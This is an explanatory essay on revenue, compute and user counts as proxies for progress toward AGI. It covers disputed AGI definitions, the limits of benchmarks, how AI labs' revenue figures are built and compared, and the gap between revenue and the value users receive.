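# Revenue, compute use and user counts as measures of progress toward AGI

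## What the three figures are meant to measure

Companies, forecasters and investors use revenue, compute use and user counts to judge how far artificial intelligence has come. Revenue is what AI companies earn by selling access to their models. Compute is the computing power that trains and runs those models, and analysts measure it in operations (FLOP), chips or gigawatts of electrical capacity. A user count is the number of accounts active on a service over some period, most often a week. All three are proxy metrics, meaning easily measured quantities that stand in for one that is hard to measure. Here that quantity is progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable work. People often use the same three figures to judge how much good the technology does, which is a separate question.

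The figures have grown very fast. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), reported that the company's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, You and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reported that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had a combined run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a yearly figure) of $105 billion by August 2026.

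People use these figures for different purposes. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has to justify the company's spending, and she treats revenue as the measure of its ability to serve its customers. Forecasters watch revenue for two reasons, according to You and Bye. It puts a "real-world handle" on how useful AI is, since buyers now pay almost ten billion dollars a month for Claude and GPT models, and it funds the compute that goes into better ones. Some forecasters also use revenue to estimate how close AI is to automating AI research. Forecasters watch compute because it shows up early, which is why Epoch AI tracks the construction of large data centres. In a 2025 report, the investment firm BOND charted training compute as a stand-in for model performance, noting that the two are "typically closely correlated". Governments use compute as a legal threshold. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024,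 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations.

### AGI has no agreed definition

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, notes that neither named a definition or a test. There is no generally accepted test. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found researchers who disagree by years about when AGI arrives, and about whether it already has. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks it came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI long before the companies took up the term, replies that a truly intelligent system wouldn't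 need to read the entire internet first.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". (*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the company's newer statement, keeps the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but leaves the term undefined.) The charter's wording invites economic measurement. If AGI is whatever outperforms people at most of the work that has a price, then the total sales of AI's work look like a way to gauge how far away AGI is. Other definitions leave out performance and use only economic results. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions from an AI evaluation group, lists one that consists of $100 billion in profits and another that consists of 10% growth in world GDP.

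In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed "levels of AGI" that grade a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The researchers matched OpenAI's definition to the Exceptional level, a much higher standard than most older definitions set.

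They also credited OpenAI's definition with offering a yardstick, but raised two problems with it. Some things that take intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined price. Economic value also appears only once somebody deploys the system, which laws, ethics or social resistance may prevent. Under their own rule, potential is enough, so an AI that could do every office job in the world but sat unreleased in a laboratory, earning nothing, would still be an AGI.

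The objection is a good one against revenue as a measure, but perhaps less so against OpenAI's charter. Read strictly, the charter's wording is also about performance and doesn't require anyone to buy the work. Revenue can also overstate progress, because a system that does one lucrative thing very well, such as writing software, could earn enormous sums without outperforming people at most work.

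### Benchmarks don't measure usefulness

People constantly test AI directly, and some of the tests aim to measure AGI itself. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% using the kinds of test batteries that psychologists give to people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, another Google DeepMind project, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) split cognition into ten faculties and propose ranking AI on each against a representative sample of adults. But they judge today's benchmarks inadequate for this. Coverage of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition has large gaps, and many good tests are public, so the answers may be in a model's training data.

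There's a more mundane problem, too. A typical benchmark lasts one to three years, by Epoch AI's reckoning, before the best models get nearly everything right and it stops telling them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get around this. It combines 41 benchmarks into a single capability score, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains, by using models that took several of the tests to work out which tests are harder. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different exams. Every model gets a capability number, every benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and the formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* ties them together:

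expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. In Epoch's example, two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on the one with the shallower slope and 25% on the steeper one, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the whole table of results. Epoch then stretches the scale to give two reference models fixed scores, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

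Those two numbers are conventions, so GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in any meaningful sense. An earlier version of the index put GPT-5 at 2.7. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that even the relative size of the gaps between models depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes. ECI is much better evidence of which model is more capable than of how much more capable it is.

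ECI uses only benchmark scores, which is its larger limitation for anyone interested in usefulness. In November 2026 Epoch's staff tried six models on real tasks from their own work. None met the group's standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. One small organisation's tasks are a thin sample, and a model that falls short of an employee can still be well worth paying for, but a top ECI score evidently doesn't mean a model can do the job. Scores are also sensitive to the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring unfamiliar environments, with the standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

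*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that scores on benchmarks built around economic tasks do not separate "economic ability" from general test-taking ability. The study covered 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, and the four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu fixed in advance. Several factors together predicted the economic scores better than a single index did with linear methods, but the single index predicted them better with tree-based methods. A single number like ECI may well lose some information, but that information is not a distinct measure of usefulness.

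Critics put this more harshly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half used a contested definition of what they tested, or none at all. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls benchmark success and deployment value "systematically disconnected". That seems too strong. One explanation You and Bye offer for the 2026 surge in revenue is that coding agents became good enough, around the end of 2025, for many more people to want them. If so, gains in capability do eventually raise revenue, but there is no established way to convert one into the other. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests that a point of ECI might one day translate into revenue, but only as a hope.

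### The chain from compute to benefit

So people turn to figures from outside the test room. What each of these can show depends on where it sits in a chain of six steps:

| Step | Figure that gauges it | Why the next step may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Compute runs models | Operations, chips, gigawatts | Chips can sit idle, and better algorithms can do more with fewer |
| Models have capabilities | Benchmark scores, ECI | Law, cost, habit or distrust can keep people from using them |
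| People adopt them | Weekly active users | Many users pay nothing |
| Buyers pay | Revenue | A price can be far from what the AI is worth to the user |
| Users gain | No routine figure | One person's gain can be another's loss |
| Society gains or loses | No routine figure | |

The companies acknowledge some of the gaps between capability, use and payment. Friar named "practical adoption" as OpenAI's focus for 2026 because people, companies and countries use much less than AI now makes possible. Epoch's polling suggests something similar, since people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. Advertising and commerce support OpenAI's free tier, where the payer is often an advertiser rather than the user. That revenue reflects what access to the user is worth to the payer.

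The chain is also circular. In Friar's account, compute leads to better models, better models to more adoption, adoption to revenue, and revenue to the next round of compute. OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion per gigawatt of compute in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Because revenue helps to buy the compute, this steady ratio isn't agreement between two independent measures. Friar also believes that more compute in those years would have brought in customers faster. If that's right, the supply of chips limited sales, and revenue reflects that supply as well as the usefulness of the models.

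Three terms distinguish the later steps. *Capability* is what an AI system can do under test, whether or not anyone uses it. *Value delivered* is the most that users would pay for the AI they use, regardless of what they actually pay. *Net benefit* is value delivered minus the costs and harms to users and everyone else. Suppose a translator would pay up to $100 a month for an AI system and pays $20. The value delivered is $100 and the revenue is $20. If the system costs $10 a month to run and the translator's clients lose $30 to uncaught mistakes, the net benefit is $60. The $20 payment doesn't affect this total because the provider gains what the translator pays. If the system were free, revenue would fall to zero, but value delivered and net benefit would stay the same.

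"Progress" can mean advances in AI's measured abilities, the spread of useful technology, or the progress of society. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) separates the three and leaves the last aside as too hard to pin down. That's reasonable for a technical report, but it means the kind of progress most people care about isn't measured.

### Three tests for a proxy

A proxy is useful if it changes when its target changes, stays constant when its target does, and continues to do both after people start trying to raise the number. Each of these conditions could fail if, for example, a town used the number of kilowatt-hours sold to measure how much its households benefit from electricity.

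When a family first replaces its oil lamps with electric light, it is better off and electricity sales rise, so sales work as a measure of the benefit. Decades later the same family has ten 60-watt bulbs, which use 2.4 kilowatt-hours over four hours each evening. It replaces them with 9-watt LEDs that give the same light for 0.36 kilowatt-hours. The family saves money, but electricity sales for its lighting fall by 85%. AI revenue can fail as a measure in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI falls about thirteenfold a year, so a buyer who wants the same work next year would pay about a thirteenth as much for it.

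In a cold winter, sales jump because everyone runs the heater for longer, but nobody is any warmer than the year before. Compute can likewise rise without a change in what it is meant to measure when a company buys chips ahead of demand, and Altman acknowledges that OpenAI buys "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". Whether this problem affects revenue depends on what revenue is meant to measure. You and Bye expect that if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more people took them up. Revenue would then be a misleading measure of capability, though it would still work as a measure of value delivered.

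Finally, the town starts to pay the utility's managers by the kilowatt-hour sold. They push wasteful heaters and lose interest in insulation, so electricity sales become a poor measure of how well people live. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. AI developers call their version "benchmaxxing", which means pursuing high benchmark scores while the model lags at the abilities those benchmarks are supposed to test. User counts and revenue can be distorted too. A company can give its product away to gain weekly users, or raise its prices to increase this quarter's revenue, without improving the model.

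## Building a revenue figure that can be compared

In the autumn of 2026 there were at least four accurate answers to the question of how much Anthropic earns in a year:

| Yearly figure | What it is |
|---|---|
| $4.6 billion | Revenue for the calendar year 2025 |
| About $35 billion | Revenue for the twelve months to 30 September 2026 |
| $68 billion | Revenue for July to September 2026, times four |
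| $81 billion | Run-rate revenue on 31 October 2026 |

The highest figure is almost eighteen times the lowest. OpenAI had two figures for September, almost $50 billion and almost $70 billion, because one of them used Anthropic's accounting method. Comparing companies' figures therefore requires checking which companies each total includes, whether it is recognised revenue or a run rate, and what date it applies to. It also requires checking how each company accounts for sales through partners and whether the total counts some dollars twice.

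### Choosing the companies

AI revenue is easiest to count at Anthropic and OpenAI because they sell little besides AI. Google and Microsoft sell AI within much larger businesses, and an assistant bundled with office software has no separate price. The $105 billion that You and Bye reported for August 2026 covers only Anthropic and OpenAI. You and Bye think these two labs make up most of the market for frontier models, since every other company that mainly develops models had a run rate below $1 billion at last report. The total is a good measure of the two labs' sales, but it leaves out Google's Gemini and is a low estimate of what the world spends on AI.

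### Recognised revenue and run rate

The evidence on Anthropic improved a lot on 26 October 2026, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission received Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company has to file an S-1 before it sells shares to the American public, and the form has to include its revenue under accounting rules. Anthropic added newer numbers in several amendments and went public in November. (The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. This has nothing to do with the $81 billion run rate.)

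Recognised revenue is what a company books as it delivers the service. If a customer pays $240 in October for a year's subscription, the company books $20 a month for twelve months. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's recognised revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, followed by $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.555 billion in the second. An amended filing added $17.0 billion for the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Sacra, a research firm, reports that Anthropic's larger customers brought in $26.1 billion over the twelve months to September, or 74% of the total, which puts total revenue for that period at about $35 billion.

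Run-rate revenue is a pace. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews on how Anthropic calculates it:

run-rate revenue = 13 × (last 28 days of usage charges) + 12 × (one month of subscriptions)

Usage charges are what customers pay by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, close enough to a year, and every 28-day window has exactly four of each weekday, so a quiet weekend more or less doesn't distort it. Suppose usage charges came to $5 billion over the 28 days and subscriptions to $1.33 billion for the month. The formula gives 13 × 5 + 12 × 1.33, or about $81 billion. (The split between the two is invented.)

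Anthropic describes the same two parts in its filing, with caveats reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company draws the figure from internal data that nobody outside the company has verified. The figure is neither a forecast nor revenue under accounting rules, and actual revenue may differ materially.

The dates explain quite well why the run rate is $13 billion higher than four times the third quarter's revenue. The quarter's revenue is an average centred on the middle of August, while the run rate is based on October alone, and sales grew in between. Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) and other press accounts, and was about $71 billion at the end of September. If August fell in between, the run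 rate averaged about $68 billion over the quarter, which matches four times the recognised revenue. Most of the gap opened in October, when the run rate rose by about $10 billion.

That agreement is a good reason to trust the $81 billion as a description of October, but the figure is much less reliable as a guide to the next twelve months. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that the filing contains a warning that growth may slow sharply. And because the window is so short, about $800 million of extra sales in a month is enough to raise the run rate by $10 billion.

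One customer could supply a good part of that. In another post, Willison (2026) repeats an anonymous consultant's story, first published by Axios, about a client that spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month because it hadn't set usage limits for its employees. Anthropic's formula would have added about $6 billion to the run rate, because it treats a month's spending as if it will recur every month for a year. The story may be exaggerated, and it dates from May, so it can't account for October's jump, but the formula would inflate any one-off purchase in the same way.

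The press often calls a run rate "annual recurring revenue", a term software companies have traditionally used for subscriptions they expect customers to renew. Usage charges don't recur in that sense. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, even though the company has committed to years of computing purchases. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. They could presumably cut their spending quickly too.

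A revenue figure is close to useless without a month attached when revenue grows this fast. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $81 billion ten months later. Forecasts can also be mistaken for current figures. Sources told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026, in a story carried by KSL as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Quoting $100 billion as the level for that autumn would be wrong by a wide margin, because Anthropic's own figures were $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion at the end of October. Reaching $100 billion would take roughly two more months of growth like October's.

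### OpenAI's figures

*OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for a share offering in the first half of 2027. The company has not yet published a prospectus, so its revenue figures still mostly reach the public through people who have seen what it tells investors. These secondhand accounts are weaker evidence than a filing, for which the company is legally liable.

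The same check still works on these figures. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. That is $40 billion annualised, compared with a September run rate of almost $50 billion. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the run rate had grown by more than 70% since the quarter began. Mills was using the higher figure of $70 billion, but if the lower one grew at the same pace, it rose from about $29 billion to about $50 billion over the quarter. The midpoint is about $40 billion, so the recognised revenue and the run rate are consistent, as they are for Anthropic.

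OpenAI's growth then stalled. Its annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and EconoTimes reports that revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's projections. If the pace holds through December, recognised revenue for the fourth quarter should be about $12.5 billion. Four times that will equal the annualised figure, because the two measures differ only while sales are rising or falling.

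A billing mistake may have temporarily lowered November's figure. OpenAI released new flagship models on 17 November, and the mistake gave most users a discount on them, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. Users who got more out of their existing plans had less reason to buy extra credits. Nobody outside the company knows how much revenue this cost, but it's another case of a few days' events affecting a figure that people read as a year's sales.

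### Gross and net booking

Many businesses buy Claude or GPT models through a cloud platform, such as Amazon's, which bills them and keeps a cut. If a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the platform's cut as an expense, which is called gross booking. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which is called net booking. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, with help from the accounting professor Francine McKenna, that both methods comply with US accounting rules. The choice depends on how a company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

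Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, according to a Reuters analysis that KSL published. On a $100 sale through a partner, it books $100 of revenue and $16 of expense, and keeps $84. If it booked the sale net of that payment, it would report $84 of revenue and keep the same amount.

Partner sales made up half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If they still do, net booking would lower its revenue by 8%. For OpenAI the choice of method matters far more:

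| Run rate, September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| As each company books it | $71 billion | Almost $50 billion |
| Both gross | $71 billion | Almost $70 billion |
| Both net (rough estimate) | About $65 billion | Almost $50 billion |

Anthropic is ahead in every row, but its lead ranges from about $1 billion to more than $20 billion. According to Mills, the $70 billion figure came about because OpenAI's investors wanted one they could compare with Anthropic's. Reporters first published it without that explanation, so when the lower figure came out nine days later, $20 billion seemed to be missing.

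A fee of 16% can't explain a difference that large. Even if all of OpenAI's sales went through partners, adding the fee back to $50 billion would give only about $60 billion. Either OpenAI receives much less than 84% of what its partners charge, or the $70 billion included something else. If OpenAI got $20 of every $100, for example, $25 billion of partner sales would explain the whole $20 billion gap. The person who spoke to Reuters said the discrepancy "mainly" arose from the comparison with Anthropic, so there may have been other causes.

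The $70 billion gross figure for September can also be confused with a forecast of the same size. In October Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year, as Dina (2026) recounts in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*.

Gross booking better measures what buyers pay for AI, because the customer in the example paid $100. Net booking is closer to what the developer has left to spend on research and chips. Either is fine as long as it applies to every company in the comparison. You and Bye's $105 billion total combines about $65 billion that Anthropic booked gross with about $40 billion that OpenAI booked net. They mention in a footnote that this inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. The total would be higher if OpenAI's revenue were also booked gross.

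### When several companies report the same dollar

Cloud platforms are only one of the places where a customer's money passes through several hands. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an AI drafting app. The app's maker spends $60 of this on a model. The model's developer spends $40 on a cloud company's fees and computers, and the cloud company spends $20 on chips. (These amounts are also invented, and they ignore the chipmaker's own suppliers.)

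| Company | Revenue it reports | What it pays the next company | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| App maker | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Model developer | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| Cloud company | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| Chipmaker | $20 | – | $20 |
| Total | $220 | | $100 |

Adding up the four companies' revenue gives a total of $220 for AI, but the law firm paid $100. Counting only sales to final customers gives $100, and so does adding up what each company keeps after paying the next. National statisticians use the same two methods to avoid double counting when they calculate GDP.

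Chip revenue is a particularly bad substitute for AI revenue because cloud companies buy chips well before those chips have earned back their cost. In a boom, chip sales therefore reflect the demand that cloud companies expect, and they can exceed everything that users currently pay for AI.

The research newsletter Exponential View has estimated revenue for the whole generative AI industry with the duplicates removed, so the law firm's $100 should be counted once, whichever companies it passes through. You and Bye report that the total was an annualised $175 billion in June 2026 and put it at close to $200 billion by August. The $175 billion is best taken as a rough figure, because removing the duplicates requires estimating how much AI companies pay one another, and few of them publish it.

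The industry total is also a different quantity from the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither figure should be used to correct the other. The two labs' combined run rate went from about $55 billion at the end of March to $105 billion in August, so in June it was probably about half the industry total. The rest would be what app makers, cloud companies and the large technology firms earn from AI beyond what they pay the two labs.

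### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, supply much of its computing power and resell its models. Anthropic's funding round in May 2026 included $15 billion from large cloud companies, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of one class of non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners".

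Critics call arrangements like this circular financing. In an extreme case, a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on the cloud company's computers. The cloud company then reports $10 billion of new revenue, even though nobody has bought anything from the lab.

But the lab's own revenue hasn't changed in this example, because an investment isn't a sale. Circular financing mainly inflates the supplier's figures, which seriously weakens cloud or chip sales as evidence of demand for AI. It can also inflate the supplier's profits. Rijo reports that in one quarter of 2026, Amazon booked more income from its investment in Anthropic than it earned from advertising, and none of that investment income came from selling AI.

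Anthropic's revenue would be circular if its customers were also its investors, or were start-ups that live on investors' money. Some of its sales surely fit this description, but probably not most of them, given how many customers it has. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each over twelve months, and about 40 million smaller ones supplied 26% of revenue. No customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest accounted for about 25% over that period, and for 21% in the third quarter. That 21% is still around $3.6 billion in three months, so it would be useful to know who the five are and whether any of them owns Anthropic shares.

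### Sales below cost

A company can also raise its revenue by charging less than its product costs to supply. OpenAI seems more likely than Anthropic to be doing this. It had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに* (2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic lost $567 million on $17.0 billion of revenue, spending about $1.03 per dollar, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before.

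Neither ratio proves that the company loses money on a typical sale, because operating costs include research and the training of future models. A lab could in principle stop paying for those and go on selling the models it has. The cost of serving paying customers would be a better measure, but labs seldom publish it. Anthropic's filing includes a similar figure, its compute and infrastructure costs. Rijo reports that these were 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48% in the second quarter of 2026. In early 2025 a sceptic could reasonably have said that Anthropic was selling computing below cost, but that is now much harder to argue. OpenAI's operating loss alone doesn't show whether it loses money on a typical sale.

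Net losses are even less informative. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar securities, which used no cash.

Sales below cost still count as revenue. They show that buyers want the product at the price charged, but not whether they would pay a price that covered the cost.

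### A checklist for reading a revenue claim

1. Find the date the figure belongs to, and check that it's a measurement and not a forecast. If there's no month, look for another source.
2. Find out whether it is recognised revenue or a run rate. For a run rate, multiply the latest quarter's recognised revenue by four and compare. Be suspicious if the gap is larger than the company's recent growth can explain.
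3. For a run rate, ask how long the window was and whether anything unusual happened in it, such as a product launch, a billing error or one enormous order.
4. Check whether the company books partner sales gross or net. Before comparing two companies, convert one of them.
5. Look at who supplied the number. Audited accounts are the best evidence, then other figures in a filing, then a company's announcement, then anonymous sources.
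6. If the figure is a total for several companies, check whether any of them sells to another. If so, count only the sales to final customers.
7. Ask whether the seller has invested in its buyers or the buyers in the seller, and whether the price covers the cost of supply.

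## Getting from revenue to the value people receive

Revenue has a large advantage over benchmark scores because it reflects what people choose to pay for. Someone who chooses to pay $20 a month for ChatGPT or Claude presumably expects at least $20 of value from it. Total subscription revenue is therefore a lower bound on the value people receive, or at least on the value they expected. Renewals are stronger evidence, because a customer who pays for a twelfth month has had eleven months to judge the product.

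The value people receive from AI can be far greater than the revenue from selling it. The difference is consumer surplus, the most that buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. Despite the name, both companies and individuals that buy AI can receive it.

value delivered = revenue + consumer surplus

Revenue covers only the first term, and the two terms can move in opposite directions.

### A price cut, worked through

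Suppose 100 million people could use an AI service, and the most they would each pay for it is spread evenly from $0 to $100 a month. At a price of $20, the 80 million who value it at more than $20 buy it, and revenue is $1.6 billion a month. The average buyer values the service at $60, halfway between $20 and $100, and so gains $40, which makes the total surplus for buyers $3.2 billion a month.

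Now a competitor forces the price down to $5. The number of buyers rises to 95 million, but revenue falls to $475 million. The average buyer values the service at $52.50 and gains $47.50, so the surplus rises to about $4.5 billion.

| Monthly price | Buyers | Revenue | Surplus | Value delivered | Value per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 50 million | $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion | $3.75 billion | $1.50 |
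| $20 | 80 million | $1.6 billion | $3.2 billion | $4.8 billion | $3 |
| $5 | 95 million | $475 million | $4.51 billion | $4.99 billion | $10.50 |
| Free | 100 million | $0 | $5 billion | $5 billion | – |

Someone who watched only revenue would think the service had lost 70% of its value when the price dropped from $20 to $5. Value delivered actually rose by 4%. Most of the change is a transfer, because the 80 million existing buyers keep $1.2 billion a month that they used to hand over. The rest comes from 15 million new buyers, who get $187.5 million of value between them. (If each costs $15 a month to serve, they cost $225 million, and net benefit falls slightly. Cheaper isn't always better for society.)

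Revenue is also a poor guide to improvements in quality. Suppose the price stays at $20, but the service improves so much that everyone would be willing to pay twice as much as before. The number of buyers rises to 90 million. Revenue grows by only an eighth, to $1.8 billion, while the value delivered more than doubles, from $4.8 billion to $9.9 billion.

### The falling price of AI

Price drops of this size are common in AI, although estimates of the pace vary with the method. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks in science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the best-value models, the price of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. This is a little slower than Epoch AI's thirteenfold estimate, and the method may partly explain the difference. Newer reasoning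 models generate a lot of text before answering, so the price per token can fall much faster than the price of a completed task.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, instead used actual sales from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every developer. Holding capability, speed and a few other features constant, they found that prices fell by 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. The average price that buyers paid fell by only 17% a year, because they kept moving to better models. Together, these figures imply that buyers get for 83 cents what would have cost about $2.86 a year earlier, but revenue includes only the 83 cents.

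AI revenue has gone up and not down partly because real customers use more when prices fall, whereas in the worked example each person buys one subscription or none. OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Many customers also want the best model available, which has become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose three- to eighteenfold a year. A rise in revenue can therefore accompany a much larger rise in value, or it can mean that customers are paying a lot more for small gains in performance.

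Revenue tracks value least closely for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* compares MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model priced at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6, priced at $25. A company that moves a job from Claude to MiniMax pays 95% less per output token, but gets the same value if MiniMax does the job just as well. If the company runs the model on its own machines, no AI developer records any revenue from the job.

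This switching is common. According to Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value*, executives increasingly send everyday tasks to the cheapest model that can handle them and save frontier models for the hardest work. Customers who never switch also benefit, because cheaper models limit what the leading labs can charge.

### How much do innovators keep?

The capture share is the part of a technology's value that its sellers keep. The most quoted estimate comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who concluded in a 2004 working paper that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation.

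Nordhaus reasoned that a firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can hold its price and keep the saving as profit, but only until rivals copy the idea and undercut it. He used data on American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 to estimate how much of the gain from new technology became extra profit and how much reached customers through lower prices. He put the innovator's initial share at around 7% and judged that it shrank by about 20% a year. On an innovation that saves $100 a year, the innovator would keep $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about $2.30 in the sixth, while the saving itself continues at $100 a year. Over the long run, the innovator keeps roughly 2.2% of the total gain.

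Nordhaus's 2.2% covers only profit beyond a normal return on capital. Customers also pay for the wages, chips and electricity that go into the product, so the price they pay is a much larger share of the value. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) misreads the number as meaning that society pays $2.20 for every $100 of welfare it gets from innovation. Because the ratio applies to excess profit, it can't be used to convert revenue into value, as in dividing the two big labs' $105 billion run rate by 0.022 to get $4.8 trillion a year. It can't be used on OpenAI's profit either, because OpenAI has no excess profit, and applying the ratio to a loss would imply that a company's products have negative value.

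Even used correctly, an average over half a century of American business from 1948 may not fit AI, because the share of value that labs keep has changed so much in a few years. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that OpenAI used to serve GPT-4 at a loss while chipmakers took the profits. He put Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt of computing power, which typically costs $10 million to $15 million. That margin is a reason to expect labs to keep more than the historical average. More recently, SpaceX has charged Anthropic $25 million or more per megawatt, so some of the labs' gain is already going to a supplier.

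Other evidence suggests that the labs will keep less. Zhang and colleagues found that a typical frontier model loses 96% of its share of OpenRouter's revenue within a year, and that rivals' newer models take about four fifths of the lost share. Part of this drop reflects the market's rapid growth, since the typical model still on sale after a year earned about as much on the platform as before. A developer's lead over its rivals carries over to its next model and erodes more slowly, by about 40–50% a year, but that is still at least twice Nordhaus's 20%. However, OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, and the data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts.

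Competition could also weaken. An OECD policy brief describes the foundation model market as dynamic over the past three years but identifies structural risks elsewhere in the AI supply chain. Nordhaus's result is a good reason to expect users to keep most of the value, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the labs will keep 2% or 20%.

### Asking people what it would take to give AI up

A more direct approach is to measure the surplus. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users of generative AI whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average valuation. Respondents can take into account that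 giving up AI means they also stop paying for it, so there's no need to subtract what they pay.

In July 2025, with 1,491 respondents, the average was $98 a month. By March 2026, with 1,908, it was $124.50. Multiplying by the number of users and by twelve months gives the national total:

$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 = $172 billion a year

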